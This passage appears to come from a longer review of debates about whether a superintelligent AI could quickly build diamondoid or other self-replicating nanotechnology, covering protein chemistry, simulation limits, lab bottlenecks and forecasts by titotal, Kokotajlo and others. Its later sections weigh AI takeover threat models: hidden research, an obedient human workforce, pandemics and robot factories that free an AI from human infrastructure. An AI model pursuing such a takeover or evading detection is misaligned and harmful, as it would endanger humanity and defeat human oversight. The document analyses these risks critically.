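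titotal had already complained that "covalently bonded" describes ordinary bacteria too, and now went through the chemistry. A protein is a long chain of amino acids, and covalent bonds hold each amino acid together and join it to the next. The chain then folds up, and various weaker forces pin the folds in place, chiefly hydrogen bonds, in which a hydrogen atom on one part of the molecule attracts an atom on another. Some proteins have covalent links between the folds as well, including keratin, the material of horn and hair. titotal counted the bonds in a picture of one folded sheet and found that about 90% were covalent. Anyone who knew some chemistry, titotal feared, would hear Yudkowsky's phrase and stop listening.

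Yudkowsky replied in December that he was talking about the weakest link. If you join steel beams with Scotch tape, the structure is only as strong as the tape. He used "static cling" to describe the weak points where flesh tears. He wanted to give a general audience a mechanical reason why flesh is weaker than diamond, so they wouldn't assume that being alive requires being soft.

He also argued that evolution had not found anything stronger because natural selection moves by small mutations, each of which has to be useful on its own. A wheel and a bearing are useless without each other, and so, he said, he knew of only three cases in which evolution had produced a freely rotating wheel. An engineer can design both at once. He thought strong bonds made the problem worse. A molecule held together by weak forces has many slight variants that also work, while one held together by strong bonds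 has few, so evolution can move among the weak designs but seldom reaches the strong ones.

Yudkowsky conceded that bone does not fit the slogan. Much of bone is mineral, with ionic bonds (attractions between oppositely charged atoms) that he took to be each as strong as a bond in diamond. He thought bone was weaker mainly because its structure is irregular and full of fault lines. This is a larger concession than he seemed to think, because it means that bond type alone does not determine a material's strength.

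An organic chemist whom titotal quoted made much the same point against both sides. Many weak bonds together can be stronger than one covalent bond. A long strand of collagen, for example, will snap before you can pull it out of its fibre. So neither titotal's 90% figure nor the weakness of any one link in Yudkowsky's chain is much of a guide to strength. Several of Yudkowsky's sentences were false as written, and titotal was right to object to them. But proteins do lose their shape easily when heated, and a densely bonded solid does not.

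A computational protein engineer defended the static cling analogy, saying it was "obviously incorrect as a matter of fact" but conveyed something important about how proteins behave. The engineer imagined a protein-like molecule held in shape entirely by covalent bonds, and predicted that it would work over a much wider range of temperatures and in many more liquids. titotal asked what such a molecule would look like and whether biology could easily build it.

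### Stiffness against flexibility

titotal's more interesting objection was that a molecular machine may not want to be stiff. An enzyme, a protein that speeds up a reaction, holds its ingredients with weak forces, changes shape around them as they react, and lets go of the product. If it held them with covalent bonds, it would have the superglue problem of the 2004 dimer tool. The organic chemist agreed only in part. Small catalysts with entirely covalent structures do exist and need not change shape much, but they are generally less active than enzymes. The chemist added that cells can take a broken protein apart and reuse the pieces, while a broken piece of diamond is very hard to recycle.

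Stiffness also makes diamond brittle. It is extremely hard, but a hammer will shatter it, and wood resists cracking better. In *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials* (2023), bhauth, a pseudonymous LessWrong writer on chemistry and engineering, reports that thin diamond films broke under tensions of 230 to 410 megapascals. Carbon fibre is stronger, cheaper and more reliable. Large pieces of any crystal are much weaker than their bonds would suggest, because they fail where cracks start. Engineers therefore prefer strong fibres in a softer material, which is also how wood is built.

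These figures are a weaker objection to diamond bacteria than to diamond bones. A machine a thousandth of a millimetre across has room for very few flaws, so it could come much closer to the ideal strength of its material. Why it would need that strength is less clear. Yudkowsky's reason is that hard machines could rip through cell membranes and white blood cells, but parasites already get through flesh, and bacteria kill people without being hard.

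The chemistry is a more serious obstacle. Yudkowsky saw little reason to think that making diamond with enzymes would be physically difficult, and supposed that evolution might just have missed the right combination of mutations. bhauth called this "very wrong". To join two carbon atoms under mild conditions, chemists and cells rely on nearby groups of atoms to stabilise the half-finished reaction. Many such reactions also pass through a temporary double bond. A carbon atom in a growing diamond already has three fixed bonds to its neighbours, so it has no room for a double bond. Attaching the fourth carbon therefore takes a radical (a molecule with an unpaired electron) or something equally reactive. One commenter had thought that enzymes might manage it, since they routinely join carbon atoms to make fats. He came to agree that it would be "VERY hard", though he could still think of a few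 possible routes.

The Ottawa experiments fit this account well. Their uncapped tool is a radical that survives because it sits in a cold vacuum with almost nothing to react with. Bones, by contrast, contain calcium phosphate because its ingredients dissolve in water and proteins can carry them. bhauth also thought that Yudkowsky underrated evolution more generally. Rotating parts are not so rare in cells, where they drive the tails of bacteria, make the cell's fuel and help unwind DNA, and they seem to evolve where they are useful.

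Earlier in 2023, bhauth made a broader case against self-replicating machines that would outdo life. If the inside of such a machine were dry, bhauth argued, its parts would stick together, because surface forces are relatively much stronger at such a small scale. If it were a vacuum, gas would leak in whenever the machine took in material, and pumping it out would take too much energy. If it were wet, the reactive chemicals needed to make diamond would react with everything around them. A machine with a diamond shell would also have trouble dividing, because it would have no way to remove carbon from the shell at low temperature. A mechanical arm would still need something like enzymes to supply it with energy and ingredients, so bhauth saw little use for the arm.

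These objections make an airborne diamond machine look much harder to build than a nanofactory in a vacuum chamber, but they do not prove it impossible. One commenter complained that bhauth changed one part of the design at a time, when a designer could change several at once. For instance, electricity or a moving rod can carry power into a sealed vacuum without letting in gas. The Ottawa tool also shows that a fairly rigid molecule can make a chosen bond without working like an enzyme, although a large microscope has to push the tool into place and check the result.

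The same commenter thought bhauth had set a high bar by asking the machines to outdo living things at what they already do well. Dry machines might never match the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which can double in 20 minutes when food is plentiful, but they could still make things that no cell can. A designer could use biology for growth and dry machinery for the products that cells can't make. titotal also favoured starting from biology, which has had more than three billion years of trial and error, and thought anyone who wanted self-replicating machines quickly should improve on what DNA can already do. titotal expected this to hold for AIs too, unless they were "godlike".

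## Could AI develop it quickly, and does the case for AI risk need it?

titotal's guess of at least 60 years assumed that research would continue at its 2023 pace. The obvious objection is that AI will speed it up. titotal takes this up near the end of *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, but only for the next decade or so, and assuming that there is no intelligence explosion (a feedback loop in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems). These are big restrictions, because Yudkowsky's scenario starts with a superintelligence that already exists. Within them, titotal argues that theory can't replace experiments and that experiments are slow.

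### Why calculation is not enough

titotal had explained the problem with theory in an earlier post about computational physics. In principle, a single equation, the Schrödinger equation, determines how the electrons in a material behave, and most of the material's properties follow from that. The difficulty is that every electron affects every other. To store the exact solution for N electrons on a grid with K points in each direction, a computer needs about K^(3N) numbers. titotal's example is the smallest unit of table salt, which has 28 electrons. Even with only ten points in each direction, that comes to 10^84 numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

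Physicists therefore use approximations. DFT, the method behind the diamond calculations, keeps track of the overall density of electrons and not of each one separately. titotal compared a simple version of DFT, called LDA, with GW, one of the most accurate methods that anyone can run on real materials. The times below are for a supercomputer with 128 processor cores, and assume that the smallest LDA calculation takes one minute:

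| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | about 16 hours | about 2 years |
| 10,000 | about 2 years | about 19,000 years |

Even GW is sometimes inaccurate. Its values for the band gap, which determines how a material conducts electricity and absorbs light, were off by 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. A superintelligence might find better approximations, but titotal pointed out that some mathematical limit exists on the accuracy anyone can get in a given time, and nobody knows where it is.

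titotal then divided Yudkowsky's scenario into five steps, from persuading a laboratory to mix the proteins to acting everywhere on Earth at once. titotal was more than 99% confident that an AI could not work out at least one of them in advance, with little or no experimentation. An AI that has to experiment needs more time, makes mistakes, and may get caught.

This is a good argument against a plan that has to work almost the first time, but it is less convincing as a general limit on what AI could design. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that predicting how a protein folds is also intractable in the worst case, yet AlphaFold made useful predictions. The commenter also suggested that a superintelligence could look for restricted areas of chemistry where simpler rules hold. An engineer only needs a method that works for the materials in the design.

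The designer would still have to check that the method works there. In the Ottawa experiments, the calculated strengths of the two competing bonds were too close to show which would break, so the researchers found out by trying it.

Another commenter imagined 10,000 of the smartest human scientists and engineers, immortal and with perfect memories, thinking for a billion years. They would have 10^30 computer operations for simulations but could do essentially no useful experiments. The commenter gave them perhaps a 40% chance of inventing the technology, and expected a superintelligence to do better. An opponent with experience in computational chemistry said that no amount of thought would get it right on the first try without new experimental data. Both relied mostly on intuition. A real AI might have far less time to think but could do some experiments, so the speed of experiments matters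 a great deal.

### The laboratory bottleneck

As titotal observed, a computer learning the board game Go can play a hundred thousand games a minute. Laboratory work is slower because people have to order parts, wait for them to arrive, prepare samples, maintain the equipment and work out why the last experiment failed. In titotal's example, a labmate has been accidentally contaminating the samples.

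titotal thought AI could help with some of this. Moriarty had suggested using machine learning to classify images, restore microscope tips and position atoms. But an AI that relies on human laboratory workers has to go at their pace. If it wants to replace them, it first needs an automated laboratory, which people would have to build, and titotal expected that to take more than a few years. The AI could not use molecular nanotechnology to speed up the construction, because it would not have it yet.

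A LessWrong commenter replied that days or weeks is not very long to wait for a simulation if an AI is patient and nobody notices what it is doing, and that even months might be acceptable. The commenter is right about simulations, but experiments often depend on the results of earlier ones, so using a hundred laboratories doesn't always make the work a hundred times faster.

titotal also thought that people would have "a very good chance of detecting and stopping" an attempt to build such machines, provided they bothered to look. The longer a project takes, and the more people and equipment it needs, the more chances there are for somebody to notice. That is reasonable, but titotal's own search is a warning. It missed the company behind the Ottawa experiments, which had filed patents. A government with powers of inspection could do much better than a blogger searching journals, but it would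 have to know what to look for.

titotal returned to AI's effect on the field in 2025, after a conference on computational materials science with about 250 attendees. About a quarter of the talks and posters were about machine learning. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, came up only in two jokes.

The most successful use of machine learning was calculating the forces between atoms. Researchers run many slow quantum calculations, train a model on the results, and use the model to simulate larger systems for longer. Some studies that used to need a supercomputer now run on a laptop. For molecules the size of aspirin, a few hundred reference calculations are enough to reproduce the results of a method more accurate than ordinary DFT. The tools for placing carbon are also fairly small molecules, so this could help design them. But the model is only as accurate as the calculations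 it was trained on, and breaking a bond is usually harder to calculate than the ordinary jiggling of a molecule.

Other projects had gone less well. In 2021, Google DeepMind released a machine-learned version of DFT. When independent researchers tried it on a wider set of materials, it was accurate for about 70% and gave no answer for the rest. Google researchers also used AI to predict 2.2 million new crystals, and a related project announced that an automated laboratory had made 43 new materials. Critics concluded that none of the 43 was new, because the laboratory had misidentified most of them and the rest were already known. The robots could mix and heat the ingredients, but the system did not reliably identify what it had made. Diagnosing results was the part of laboratory work that titotal expected to stay slow.

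AI has made much faster progress in mathematics, where it has solved problems that had been open for decades. Programs such as Lean can check every step of a proof, so an AI can try an idea, find the mistake and try again entirely on a computer. Nothing comparable exists for a new chemical tool, since even a perfect simulation of the intended molecule would not reveal that someone had contaminated the sample.

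So progress in mathematics is not direct evidence that AI could build a nanofactory quickly. But it does weaken titotal's assumption that there will be no intelligence explosion in the next decade, because AI research, like mathematics, happens largely on computers.

### A million superintelligences

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, thought titotal had answered the wrong question. In the comments on *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, he agreed that ordinary human science would probably not produce a nanofactory in our lifetimes, though Drexler and the young Yudkowsky had once expected it to. He wanted to know whether a million superintelligences could do it in a few years. If it took them ten years or more, he thought, they would probably have better ways of taking over the world.

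The two then exchanged probabilities, which both described as guesses:

| Claim | Kokotajlo | titotal |
|---|---|---|
| A diamondoid nanofactory is physically possible | about 80% | 0–10% |
| Some more impressive replicator is possible, from any material | 95% | above 95% |
| If it is possible, a galaxy of superintelligences could build it in a million years | "of course" | almost certain |
| Something like a powerful nanofactory will get built | about 50% | no figure |
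| It will be made of diamondoid | about 5% | no figure |

The first row shows a real disagreement about chemistry. titotal justified such a low figure by arguing that a diamondoid factory needs a long series of processes to work, and that one impossible step would ruin it. titotal's examples of possible problems were tools sticking together and picking up stray hydrogen. The Ottawa results make 0% look too low, though they come from one tool working at a time.

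The agreement in the second row is loose, because Kokotajlo meant something dramatically more impressive and programmable than ordinary life, while titotal meant anything self-replicating that outperforms bacteria and viruses, and had "no idea" how far beyond them it could go. Muireall, a commenter, added that the main attraction of diamondoid is that it should be stiff enough for every operation to go exactly as planned. Machines made of softer materials would have to tolerate failures and repair themselves, which would make them much more like biology and not necessarily easier to design.

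Kokotajlo's own numbers are not very favourable to diamondoid bacteria either. He thought a diamondoid factory was probably possible but would take far more research than one made of some other material that was merely good enough. In November 2023, Yudkowsky began the comment in which he switched to "covalently bonded" bacteria by saying that he "broadly" endorsed "this reply", meaning Kokotajlo's first comment, which contains these numbers. That does not commit him to the 5% figure, but it suggests that he was not attached to diamond.

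The remaining question was how much a million superintelligences could achieve with the resources of one planet. Kokotajlo argued that nobody knows how much more research is needed, so the estimate should be spread over many factors of ten. To illustrate, he gave the first factor of ten a 5% chance of being enough, the next one 5% of the remaining probability, and so on. After n factors of ten, the chance of success is 1 − 0.95^n. A million times as much research gives about a 26% chance, ten billion times as much gives about 40%, and reaching 50% takes more than ten trillion times as much.

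The 5% was only an example, and the starting point was very low, since titotal had found just ten months of experiments on diamond. But the calculation shows how much the speed of development depends on which kind of research is scarce. A million superintelligences might do trillions of times as much thinking about the problem as people have done, but it is hard to see how they could run that many times more experiments in a few years. Kokotajlo was unsure whether the main constraint would be experimental data or computing power for simulations, while titotal thought it would be experiments.

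Kokotajlo disputed that relying on people would limit the AI to a human pace, because they would only be carrying out its instructions. He thought superintelligences with an obedient nation working for them might build an automated laboratory in less than a year, and would need a few years at most. His argument has some merit, because much of the time in a laboratory goes on deciding what to do next, and a better idea can remove a slow step, as when the Ottawa group swapped the roles of tip and surface. But deliveries and construction still take time, however good the instructions are.

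titotal asked whether somebody in this obedient nation would not tip off the rest of the world. If the AIs could control people's minds well enough to prevent that, why would they need nanotechnology? Kokotajlo said he had never assumed the work would be secret, and agreed that secrecy would make it significantly harder. He later added that the AIs might invent nanotechnology after taking over. titotal answered that this would be interesting but irrelevant to whether nanotechnology could defeat humanity, which was the reason for discussing it. titotal was right about that, and the concession matters, because an AI with a nation at its command has already got most of the power that the nanotechnology was supposed to give it.

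Kokotajlo and titotal also disagreed about whether a million superintelligences would exist. Kokotajlo thought they probably would by 2030, because the hard part is making the first one, and the computers would then be available to run copies. titotal called this "a very wild claim", did not expect to live to see millions of them, and doubted that they would all cooperate. titotal suggested that some might betray the plan to get an advantage from humans, or that the first few might stop others from being built.

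Kokotajlo went on to found the AI Futures Project and write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives by the end of the decade. According to Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed him after it came out, he had moved his median date for superintelligence from 2027 to 2029 and saw a 10–20% chance of a long plateau in AI progress. Others, such as the researcher Ege Erdil, expect a longer wait. Even so, Kokotajlo's 2023 claim looks much less wild now, though faster progress does not settle whether the copies would cooperate.

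At the end of the exchange, Kokotajlo argued that titotal's reasoning would have ruled out aeroplanes and automobiles in 1600. titotal replied that "at least 100 years off" would have been correct. Kokotajlo then pointed out that the world economy took about 600 years to double then and takes about 20 years now. If technology has sped up by the same factor of 30, a hundred years in 1600 corresponds to about three years today. The comparison is a reason not to extrapolate from the current rate of research, but economic growth is a poor guide to how quickly one particular experiment can be done.

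Ben Snodin, who collects resources on extreme risks from advanced nanotechnology, took a position between the two. He thought the technology was so hard to develop that it would come relatively late even if AI sped everything up, though that could still be soon in calendar time.

### The ship and its boilers

If titotal is right and the diamondoid scenario fails, AI may still be dangerous, but people have reason to trust Yudkowsky's warnings about it somewhat less. A LessWrong commenter compared him to a passenger, Alice, who insists that a ship will sink because its boilers are about to explode. When an expert explains that the boilers are fine, Alice says the ship will sink anyway because it is going to hit a sandbar. She might be right, but the other passengers should trust her prediction somewhat less than before, particularly if she has repeated the story about the boilers many times.

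Another commenter objected that the original theory was that a clever saboteur is on board, and that the boilers are one possible answer to people who keep asking how anyone could sink a ship. Ruling out the boilers did not measurably change this commenter's estimate of the risk, because the saboteur could do something else. The first commenter replied that if the ten clearest ways people could think of to sink the ship all turned out not to work, the estimate ought to fall, so ruling out one of them should lower it a little.

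The first commenter's logic is stronger, but the size of the change depends on how many other routes there are. If there are ten independent routes, each with a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 89%, and removing one route lowers it to about 87%. With only two such routes, removing one lowers it from 36% to 20%.

Real routes are not independent, though. If nanotechnology fails because experiments are slow, any other plan that needs a radically new technology also becomes less likely. A problem specific to diamond would affect the other plans much less. titotal's point about laboratories is therefore a bigger challenge to Yudkowsky's wider argument than the ten months of bad images, even though the post covers diamond at much greater length.

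Kokotajlo thought the failure of one design was very little evidence. People in the 19th century could not have described a working aeroplane correctly, but some could reasonably predict that people would fly. *If Anyone Builds It* similarly argues that a scientist in 1850 could not have guessed most of the next century's inventions, but that scientists have foreseen some technologies decades or even centuries before anyone built them. These are reasonable grounds for expecting surprises, but they don't justify Yudkowsky's confidence in presenting this particular example as a lower bound.

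### Does the AI need its own factories?

The main purpose of nanotechnology in the scenario is to free the AI from human infrastructure. Several readers overlooked this when they thought nanotechnology was unnecessary because an engineered disease could kill people without it. If a pandemic killed everyone, the AI would soon run out of electricity and replacement computer chips unless it could also replace human workers, which is harder than killing them.

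There are slower ways to do that. One reader wondered why anyone would start with tiny self-replicating machines when larger ones should be easier. Robots that mine, manufacture and build more robots would together form a self-replicating system, and they would need no new chemistry. But they would take up a lot of space and be hard to hide. An AI could also keep people working for it, as in Kokotajlo's obedient nation, until the robots were ready. The commenter with the 10,000 immortal scientists considered Yudkowsky's arguments about nanotechnology mostly unimportant, because weaker AIs would make human workers obsolete before an extremely powerful superintelligence appeared.

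Another LessWrong commenter therefore argued that fast nanotechnology is essential to the story in which an AI kills everyone with no warning or visible preparation, but not to the wider claim that AI could take over. According to a reply, Yudkowsky often says that the wider claim doesn't depend on it, which is consistent with calling the scenario a lower bound. Losing the sudden version would still matter, because people would have more time to notice a takeover that depends on robot factories or human helpers, and more ways to interfere with it. But they might welcome the factories, which would make the warning much less useful.

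In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares still argue that AI could develop new technology quickly. The book's *Resources for Chapter 6* lists the objections that the chapter answers. One is that the technology they imagine is impossible science fiction, and another is that even a superintelligence would need a long time to gain a decisive technological advantage. These are close to titotal's two objections. The online supplement discusses nanotechnology at length as one example of what an advanced AI might develop.

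The book also tells a long fictional story of a takeover, in which a disease leaves the survivors increasingly dependent on AI and robots take over more of the work. The story does not begin with diamondoid bacteria, and the most advanced technology comes later. People and robots maintain the AI's infrastructure while it does the research, so it could wait for slow experiments.
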